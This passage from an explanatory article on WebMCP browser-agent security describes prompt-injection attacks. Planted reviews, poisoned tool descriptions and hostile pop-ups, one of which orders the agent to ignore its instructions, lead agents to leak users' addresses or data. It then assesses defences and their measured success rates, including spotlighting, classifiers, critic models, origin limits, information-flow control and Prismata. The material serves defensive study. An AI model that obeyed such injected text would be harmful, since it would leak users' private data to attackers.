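Even after ChatGPT has permission to interact with a website, it asks the user again before making a purchase, deleting data, changing account settings, sending a message or sharing personal information, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI applies the same confirmation rules to WebMCP tools as to other browser tasks.

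The company also treats tool definitions and results as untrusted and reviews every tool call for safety, according to an earlier article by Search Engine Journal. The user doesn't take part in this review. Users can turn site tools off in the browser's settings.

On the trip, ChatGPT would therefore ask at least three times, once for the site and once for each payment. If it classified the hotel payment by what the tool appeared to do, the false `readOnlyHint` would not matter. OpenAI hasn't published how often its classification is right, so it's hard to know how well this works against a tool with a misleading name. ChatGPT might also ask a fourth time, for permission to share the traveller's passport details. None of the counts in the table include that request.

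OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an agent that can wait while the user signs in. The built-in browser keeps its own cookies, so the agent starts without the logins from the user's main browser. Someone who is logged in to their bank in Chrome may have to log in again before ChatGPT can use the account, which is inconvenient but works as a kind of consent.

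ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, is more limited. It shows the user the action it proposes and stops if a website requires a step it doesn't support. At launch it could not sign in to websites, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. An attacker who tricked it therefore could not use the victim's account on a shop.

Since June, people have also been able to choose how often ChatGPT asks about connected apps, the services they have linked to it. The options include always asking and asking before making changes (OpenAI, 2026). The second option resembles the trip example's rule of asking the user about calls without a read-only label. Like that rule, its value depends on knowing which calls make changes.

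Site owners can also leave the decision to the user. Shopify's `proceed_to_checkout` tool takes the customer to the checkout page with the current basket but doesn't complete the purchase. An agent that obeyed a malicious review could still fill the basket and open the checkout, but it would have to get through the ordinary payment form to spend anything. This seems a better safeguard than a label because it limits what the tool can do instead of describing it, but it depends on the site's owner choosing to use it.

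### Where the browser makers and reviewers stand

People mainly disagree about whether an interface like WebMCP has to solve any of these problems. Google thinks it mostly can't. In February 2026, Google developer Andre Cipriani Bandarra said the agent, not the interface, is responsible for defending against prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database*. The labels and `requestUserInteraction` fit this view because they give an agent information and let it decide what to do.

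Microsoft's engineers have taken much the same position in the group, though Walderman has put more emphasis on the browser as a mediator for ordinary users. In *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, Brosset (2026) wrote that Microsoft's Edge team cares about keeping both the human and the developer in the loop.

A reviewer of Huang's questionnaire argued that if the specification doesn't defend against the misuse of sensitive tools, it should state this plainly. Huang replied that some protections would remain recommendations for agent developers, but he didn't want to rule out better protections in future. The reviewer answered that admitting a gap now wouldn't prevent anyone from closing it later. That seems right, and agent developers would also learn from a plain admission how much of the work falls to them.

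In a technical note of 28 February, Paola Di Maio (2026), who takes part in a W3C group on AI and knowledge representation, pointed out that the draft's security section was empty and that nothing defined how users should consent to an agent's use of tools. She advised developers to experiment with WebMCP but keep it off live sites until the security model existed. She also criticised companies for selling security products for a specification that had not yet defined what security meant. Earlier that month, Tom Jones had called the proposal a "privacy / security nightmare" on a W3C mailing list. Hofmann (2026) replied that a separate document already described the main risks and that the group was discussing them.

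The draft has since gained a section on security and mitigations, so Di Maio's first complaint is out of date. Her second complaint, about permissions, still largely applies, since Cáceres made the same point seven months later. By then, Shopify had added WebMCP tools to its shops, and ChatGPT could call them.

WebKit objects to more than the missing consent step. Its team argues that an agent should work through the same page as the user, and its concerns also include privacy, security, and the draft's duplication of things the web already does. Osman (2026) reports in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* that Google responded by asking whether WebKit would accept WebMCP if it consisted only of tools built from forms, and what changes would make the JavaScript tools acceptable.

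Osman argues that a tool should have to operate a real control on the page. His reason is that sites would then have an incentive to keep those controls accessible to people with disabilities, but the requirement would also help with consent. In one of the specification's examples, a tool adds an item to the basket by contacting the server directly, without using the page, so a user who wanted to check what the agent was doing would have nothing to watch. If the tool had to press the visible button, the user could at least see which button it pressed.

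VanderSloot announced that Mozilla's position is neutral. Osman reports that a Mozilla reviewer was willing to look again once there was evidence of how sites use the feature. In October, Farolino told the W3C's reviewers that he was changing the interface to win Mozilla's support, and asked them to wait for Mozilla's updated position.

The reviewers published their interim views on 26 October 2026. They see value in WebMCP but have not agreed on how serious its problems are. They plan a separate document on the security, privacy and identity delegation issues that browser agents raise in general. One of their concerns is directly about consent, since users might not know whether a page offers tools, or which ones, without asking the agent. Cáceres, one of the strongest critics on the panel, also contributed to WebKit's statement, so the two objections are not fully independent.

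## Defences built into the agent and the browser

A user who approves requests out of habit won't catch every attack, so agent developers and browser makers also need defences that don't depend on the user. Some of these reduce the chance that injected text misleads the model, and others limit the damage when it does.

The instruction planted in the kettle review, to send the user's address to another seller, could fail at either stage. The model might ignore it because the agent had marked the review as untrusted. Or the model might follow it and attempt to send the message, but a separate check might block the call. A tester who counts only leaked addresses would record the same result in both cases.

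### Marking text the agent should not obey

A common defence is *spotlighting*. The agent's code marks text from outside, and the developer's standing instructions tell the model to treat marked text as information, not commands. Chrome for Developers describes two ways to do this in its advice to agent developers.

*Delimiters* are tags that the agent puts before and after the reviews. They add almost no overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into a review, making the rest of that review seem to be outside the marked text. Google considers delimiters suitable for low risks. A developer could make the tag harder to guess by generating a new random one for each call, but the model might still mistake something else for the end of the marked text.

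With *Base64*, the agent re-encodes the whole text in an alphabet of 64 characters, turning every three bytes into four characters, so the text grows by a third. The encoding also disguises any closing tag in the review, so the tag can't end the marked text early. Google recommends Base64 for high risks. But the model has to decode the reviews to find out whether the kettle is noisy, so it also reads the malicious instruction and can still follow it. Google gives no attack success rates for either method.

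Sites can help by putting `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text from users or other outside sources. An agent that marks only labelled results will miss untrusted text from any site that left the label off, whether by accident or on purpose. Google's advice is inconsistent. It recommends spotlighting labelled results, but its sample instruction to the model treats everything that WebMCP tools return as untrusted, which is safer.

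Marking tool results does not protect against attacks in tool definitions. Google's sample encodes only the results, and Google recommends scanning descriptions instead. An agent built from the sample would therefore pass a poisoned description to the model unmarked.

The agent could mark definitions too, but it would need a different rule for them, because the model has to follow the legitimate instructions they contain. The rule might be that the model follows a description's guidance on the tool it describes and disregards anything about other tools. The model would then disregard the claim in the parking tool's description that every booking needed a home address, but it would also disregard an honest shop's note that customers must choose a delivery slot before checkout.

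### Training and scanning

Developers also train models on examples of injected instructions to teach them to ignore such instructions. OpenAI used an automated attacker to do this. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), of Chrome's security team, writes that Google has trained Gemini, the model behind Chrome's own agent, on known attacks.

A *classifier* is a separate model that estimates whether text contains an injected instruction. Google advises developers to scan page text and tool descriptions before the agent runs any tool, and to scan each result afterwards. Chrome's agent has a classifier that checks every page while the main model is planning, and blocks actions that stem from text it has flagged. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag every injected instruction.

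False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million in Common Crawl. In a million such pages, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise roughly 10,000 false alarms for eight real cases. Agents don't visit a random sample of the web, so the ratio they encounter will differ, but developers still have a strong reason to let doubtful text through.

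Google recommends returning an error if a classifier finds an injection in a tool result. On the marketplace, this would protect the user's address, but a seller could sabotage a rival by posting an easily detected injection in the reviews of the rival's kettle, which would stop agents from reading any of them. If the tool returned each review separately, an agent could avoid this by dropping only the suspicious one.

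A classifier can also look better in tests than it is, because an injection is easier to spot on a short, clean page. *BrowseSafe* (2025) therefore places its attacks in realistic HTML, with about as much distracting material as agents encounter in practice. It proposes several layers of defence, some in the model and some in the software around it.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Fixed attacks are a weak test of these methods, because a real attacker can rewrite a text until it gets past the classifier and still persuades the agent. Having to do both limits the wording, but still leaves a great many ways to phrase a request.

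Two papers from July 2026 criticise defences that rely on the model. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, write that these defences have gradually improved but that adaptive attacks still get past them at high rates. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, make the stronger claim that adaptive attacks "reliably bypass" them. Both teams rely on earlier studies for these claims, and each proposes its own alternative, so they have some reason to stress the weaknesses.

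Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. Across 200 attempts, its safeguards protected only about a quarter of the graphical-interface cases that attackers could break without them. In the later browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded with safeguards on. The tests are too different to show how much of the improvement came from better safeguards, but "reliably bypass" may be too strong for the newest products.

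### A critic that doesn't read the page

A *critic* is a second model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Chrome's version is called the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads the page and proposes an action. The critic receives the user's goal and a short description of the action, but not the page's text, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main model makes a new plan. After several rejections, it can hand control back to the user.

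In the kettle review example, the critic would compare the user's question about noise with a proposed message that sends the user's address to a shop. It wouldn't need to know why the main model proposed the message. The planted review can't directly influence the critic, because the critic never reads it.

The separation is incomplete, especially with WebMCP. Google suggests that critics compare the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, but the site wrote the name, and the model that wrote the arguments may already be following an attacker's instructions. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic directly, which seems accurate.

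A critic also has trouble with plausible extra steps. In the WebMCP experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents were working on a sales report when a hostile tool was presented as a required step. A critic strict enough to reject the call because the user never asked for it would also reject many legitimate steps that users don't mention, such as checking stock before placing an order.

Critics may be more useful for checking what data a call contains. Google recommends that critics allow personal information in a call's arguments only when the tool strictly needs it. For the dress search, a critic could remove the shopper's pregnancy status and leave the size and price.

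There is little public evidence on how well this works. Parker gives no success rates, and neither does Berschadski (2026), whose Google post for business customers, *Future Mode Part 2*, says the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of Chrome's agent defences.

### Limits on which sites the agent can reach

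The same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from carrying text between sites, so Chrome's designers added limits on the agent itself. For each task, a *gating function* decides which origins are relevant. Like the critic, it doesn't see untrusted page text. The design has one list of origins that the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type.

A gating function could have stopped the attack on Comet, because summarizing a Reddit page does not require access to Perplexity's account page or Gmail.

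A misled agent could also leak data by opening a web address that contains the data. Chrome therefore lets the model open an address it has composed only if that address is already known and public. Ordinary code performs this check, so the wording on a page cannot override it.

Parker says that Chrome began with a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent may act. Under the full design, the model wouldn't see frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. The same rule would make sense for WebMCP, because its draft gives a browser's agent the tools from every frame in the tab. The model would then not see an unrelated advertisement's tool descriptions.

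Origin limits don't help with the kettle review, though, because the agent reads the review and sends the message on the same marketplace, which it needs for the task.

Finer limits would have to apply within a site. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose a browser sandbox that restricts an agent's *ambient authority*, the rights it has simply because it works in the user's logged-in browser. According to Nikolić and colleagues, this sandbox applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to the site's server.

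That could suit WebMCP well, because a request to cancel an order may look the same whether it comes from a button or a tool with a misleading name. But somebody has to work out what each request does on each site, and the browser would have to distinguish requests made for the agent from the page's own.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach, *information-flow control*, attaches labels to data and has ordinary code check them before each action. The labels record who may receive the data (confidentiality) and whether an outsider could have influenced it (integrity).

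Either label could stop the attack through the kettle review. A rule attached to the user's address might let the agent send it to the marketplace for a delivery, but not to other sellers. Or the agent might be allowed to answer the user after reading strangers' reviews, but need approval to send messages. The code doesn't have to recognise the malicious sentence in either case.

Nobody can reliably tell which words in the context influenced a model's output, so a strict system has to assume that all of them did. After the agent reads a single review, such a system would treat everything the agent writes as suspect. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these systems can provably block unsafe actions but currently appear to have significant drawbacks.

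Nikolić and colleagues reduce this drawback by replacing each review with a placeholder, so that strangers' text never enters the main agent's context. When the agent needs information from a review, it sends a question to a separate, quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or an item from a fixed list. The question might be whether a reviewer found the kettle noisy. The planted instruction could make the quarantined model answer wrongly, but the main agent would still receive only "yes" or "no".

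The method protects the agent's actions better than it protects the agent from false information. An attacker could still make the answer false, for example by making a quiet kettle seem noisy.

The team tested three models on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, and the agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it. With the defence, a typical task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much, although around 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to read. The team separately tested the defence against strengthened versions of attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and none succeeded.

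For the main tests, the researchers assumed that a site's owner labels the untrusted parts of each page. When they labelled GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand, they needed 15 to 30 rules per site. Because a yes or a number can't answer a request for a quotation, one version also lets the quarantined model return free text if the user approves it.

### What WebMCP adds for these defences

WebMCP should make some of this easier on honest sites. Villa and Tan point out that an ordinary web agent's action may be just "click element 101", which could buy a kettle or send a message depending on the page. A call to `message_seller` gives a checking program much more information, because it includes the tool's name, the recipient and the text.

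But these checks depend on who wrote the tool definitions. Nikolić and colleagues write that agents with tools can plan from the interface definitions without reading untrusted content. That works if the agent's developer has vetted the definitions, but in WebMCP the website writes them, so the definitions themselves can contain an attack.

The same problem affects a proposal by Piet and others that agents write a complete plan, using typed, trusted functions for each website, before reading anything untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues object that someone would have to build and maintain those functions for every site. WebMCP could supply typed functions with little work, but it would not make them trustworthy.

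Model Context Protocol listed `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint` among the proposed MCP labels. A data-flow system could rely on such labels only as far as it trusted whoever set them.

### Misled agents that leaked nothing

Lee and colleagues tested two defences against their WebMCP attacks. To stop scripts from replacing tools, they tied each tool's name to an origin when a script registered the tool, and rejected later registrations of that name from other origins. They countered persuasive descriptions by intercepting every call to a third-party tool and restricting which arguments the tool could receive.

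Without the defences, the attacks succeeded in 36% to 100% of runs, depending on the type. The defences reduced the success rate to 0% for every type. In most attempts the attack still got the agent to call the target tool, but the attacker received no data. Lee and colleagues conclude that misleading a model and leaking data are separate problems. The result suggests that a defence can work without making the model any harder to fool.

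The zeros warrant more caution because the researchers simulated the separate origins outside the browser, whereas a real third-party script would share the site's origin.

The rule as they describe it also doesn't explain the result for the registration race, in which the hostile tool registers first. Rejecting the later registration would block the site's genuine tool and keep the hostile one. The test program presumably had some other way to determine which origin should own the name, and a browser would need one too.

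Restricting arguments is more promising, but its effectiveness depends on which arguments a tool may still receive. If a third-party tool could accept a short note, a persuasive description might get the agent to put the sales figures in it. Lee and colleagues report no test in which the attacker adapted to the defence.

They also report that task completion was "comparable to the baseline", but give no figures. If the baseline is the same attacks without a defence, most users whose tools had been replaced would have kept their data but still not finished their task.

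### Prismata: removing buttons as well as text

Villa and Tan's system, Prismata, from UC Berkeley, sits between the browser and the agent. It filters what the agent sees on each page and blocks actions that the task doesn't need. It works in several steps:

1. For each button, link or field, Prismata takes only the chain of page elements that enclose it, from the top of the page down. A model looks at this chain and the user's task, and decides whether the task needs the control. On the marketplace, the planted review isn't part of the chain around the button for messaging sellers, so it can't influence the decision.
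2. Another check works down through the page one layer at a time, and labels each layer before it reveals the next. A heading such as "Reviews" shows that strangers' text is coming. Everything below then gets a lower level of trust, which nothing inside can raise.
3. A model that sees only the user's task decides which kinds of content the task requires, such as reviews or advertisements.
4. Ordinary code removes the unnecessary content, makes necessary but untrusted content read-only, and rejects any action on a blocked control. If the checks disagree, the stricter one applies.

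The agent needs the reviews to answer a user's question about noise, so it may still read the malicious instruction. But by then Prismata should already have disabled the message button.

The researchers tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. They attacked the agent with pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was already finished, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking on it.

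| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion message | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Order to ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| None | — | — | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% on average. When there was no attack, it lowered the task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The agent failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the reduction might be larger or smaller for a better agent.

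Pop-ups are a fairly easy case for Prismata, because hardly any task needs them and it can remove them. A planted review in a task that requires reviews would be a harder test. The email-change task from WASP comes closer to an attack through a site's genuine features, but the attack succeeded only once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, which is too small a difference to mean much.

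In an adaptive test on 20 tasks, the three attacks succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. An attack that could beat Prismata on one task in ten would still fail on every task in a random sample of 20 about 12% of the time.

Villa and Tan also examined 5,664 saved web pages to see how often their method would have to judge a control after reading untrusted text. Of 90,408 places with such text, 1,086 contained a control, and 94 of these had no earlier heading or other clue to judge it by. The paper reports this as about 0.1% of all places, but it is 8.7% of those that contained a control. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and only 15 were buttons, fields or similar controls. The gap therefore seems small on most sites, but an attacker can choose where to post and would look for a site that has this gap.

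The extra checks also take time and money. In a matched comparison on 20 tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused stored answers for page layouts it had already processed. Combined model time rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, but many of the requests can run at once, so the user's wait would grow by less.

Prismata doesn't yet cover WebMCP tools. Its security argument assumes that every action targets a visible page element and that no action can run arbitrary code, but a tool call runs a function the site supplies. It also excludes hostile scripts running under the site's own origin, the attack Lee and colleagues studied.

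### When the task requires a hostile site

Defending the agent is harder when the site's operator is the attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant that a friend recommended in an email, and the restaurant's site is malicious. Blocking the site would also prevent the agent from making the booking.

| Defence | What it can still do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text | Mark everything from the site, whatever its labels | The agent still has to use the tool descriptions |
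| Classifier | Catch familiar or clumsy instructions | The site can test its wording in advance, or ask for data without giving an order |
| Critic | Reject calls or data that don't fit the request | It sees the site's name for a tool, not what the tool does |
| Origin limits | Keep the agent away from unrelated sites | The hostile site is on the list |
| Data-flow controls | Hold back data that the booking doesn't need | The site can misuse whatever it properly receives |
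| Lee and colleagues' checks | Restrict outside companies' tools | The hostile tools belong to the site itself |
| Prismata or masking | Limit text that the site presents as coming from others | They treat the operator's own text as trustworthy |

Villa and Tan limit their protection to benign sites, and Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest site owner. Nikolić and colleagues argue that visiting a malicious site is unsafe anyway, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. This argument understates the protection browsers already provide. People land on hostile pages fairly often, and the same-origin policy normally stops those pages from reading their email. Agents create a new danger because one that has read the email could disclose it to a hostile page.

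They also suggest using their system on a list of trusted sites and less certain defences elsewhere. This is practical because a few sites receive much of the web's traffic. But it gives users the weakest protection on unfamiliar sites, where they need protection most.

Origin limits only partly protect the user in the restaurant example. The agent must read the email and write to the restaurant's site, so both origins belong on Chrome's lists. If a tool description claimed that the restaurant needed the whole invitation, the lists alone would not stop the agent from sending it.

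A stricter rule could let the agent send the restaurant only a date, a time, a name and a number of guests from the email. The agent's code would block the rest of the email, whatever instructions the tool description contained. The rule is weaker if the booking form has a field for special requests, because a free-text field can hold almost anything. The agent could leave that field empty unless the user had dictated its contents.

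Even this wouldn't stop the restaurant from taking a deposit and cancelling the table, a risk that a person booking by hand would also face. But a good defence can keep the restaurant from getting more than a careful person would have given it.

### Who is responsible for what

No single party can provide all of these defences, because each controls a different part of the system.

| Party | What it can provide | What it can't ensure |
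|---|---|---|
| Specification | Common labels, rules for sharing tools, a description of the threats | That agents use a particular model, classifier or critic |
| Browser | A reliable origin for each tool, enforcement of frame rules, origin limits for its own agent | That a tool does what its definition claims |
| Agent developer | Marking, scanning, critics, limits on data, confirmations | That the site's labels are true |
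| Site | Accurate labels, careful sharing, short descriptions, control over outside scripts | How a visiting agent treats its text |

Chrome for Developers advises site developers to keep descriptions and results short, partly to avoid triggering agents' safeguards. It also advises agent developers to reject tool responses above a set length. Some agents could therefore reject all the reviews from an honest site that returns too many at once.

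The same company sometimes makes both the browser and the agent. Google can connect its critic and origin limits directly to Chrome, but the developer of an extension has to build equivalents. Two agents in the same browser may therefore protect the user very differently on the same page, and the site can't supply the protections that one of them lacks.

Work on the specification's threat model has been slower than work on its features. The threat model was still missing in May 2026. According to W3C, a draft existed by the 20 August meeting, but the privacy reviewers had not yet officially responded. At that meeting, the group also agreed to add another label, for debugging tools, so that agents can distinguish them from tools meant for users.

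Issue 106 in the WebMCP project would create a shared set of test attacks. Anyone implementing WebMCP would have to protect against at least those attacks, which would give sites and users a minimum standard across different agents.

The idea is sensible, but the group would have to define "protect against". A model that resists an attack 99 times may obey it the next time, so the definition should state how many times each attack is tried and how often it may succeed. The set should also include poisoned tool definitions, which most existing tests leave out, and count data leaks separately from cases where the model was only misled. Without that separation, an agent like the one in Lee and colleagues' defence test could fail for calling a hostile tool even though it sent the attacker nothing.

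A public set of test attacks would also become outdated quickly, since developers could train on it and attackers could use attacks that aren't in it. Its maintainers could keep some attacks secret and add new ones regularly, but somebody independent of the agent developers would then have to run the tests.
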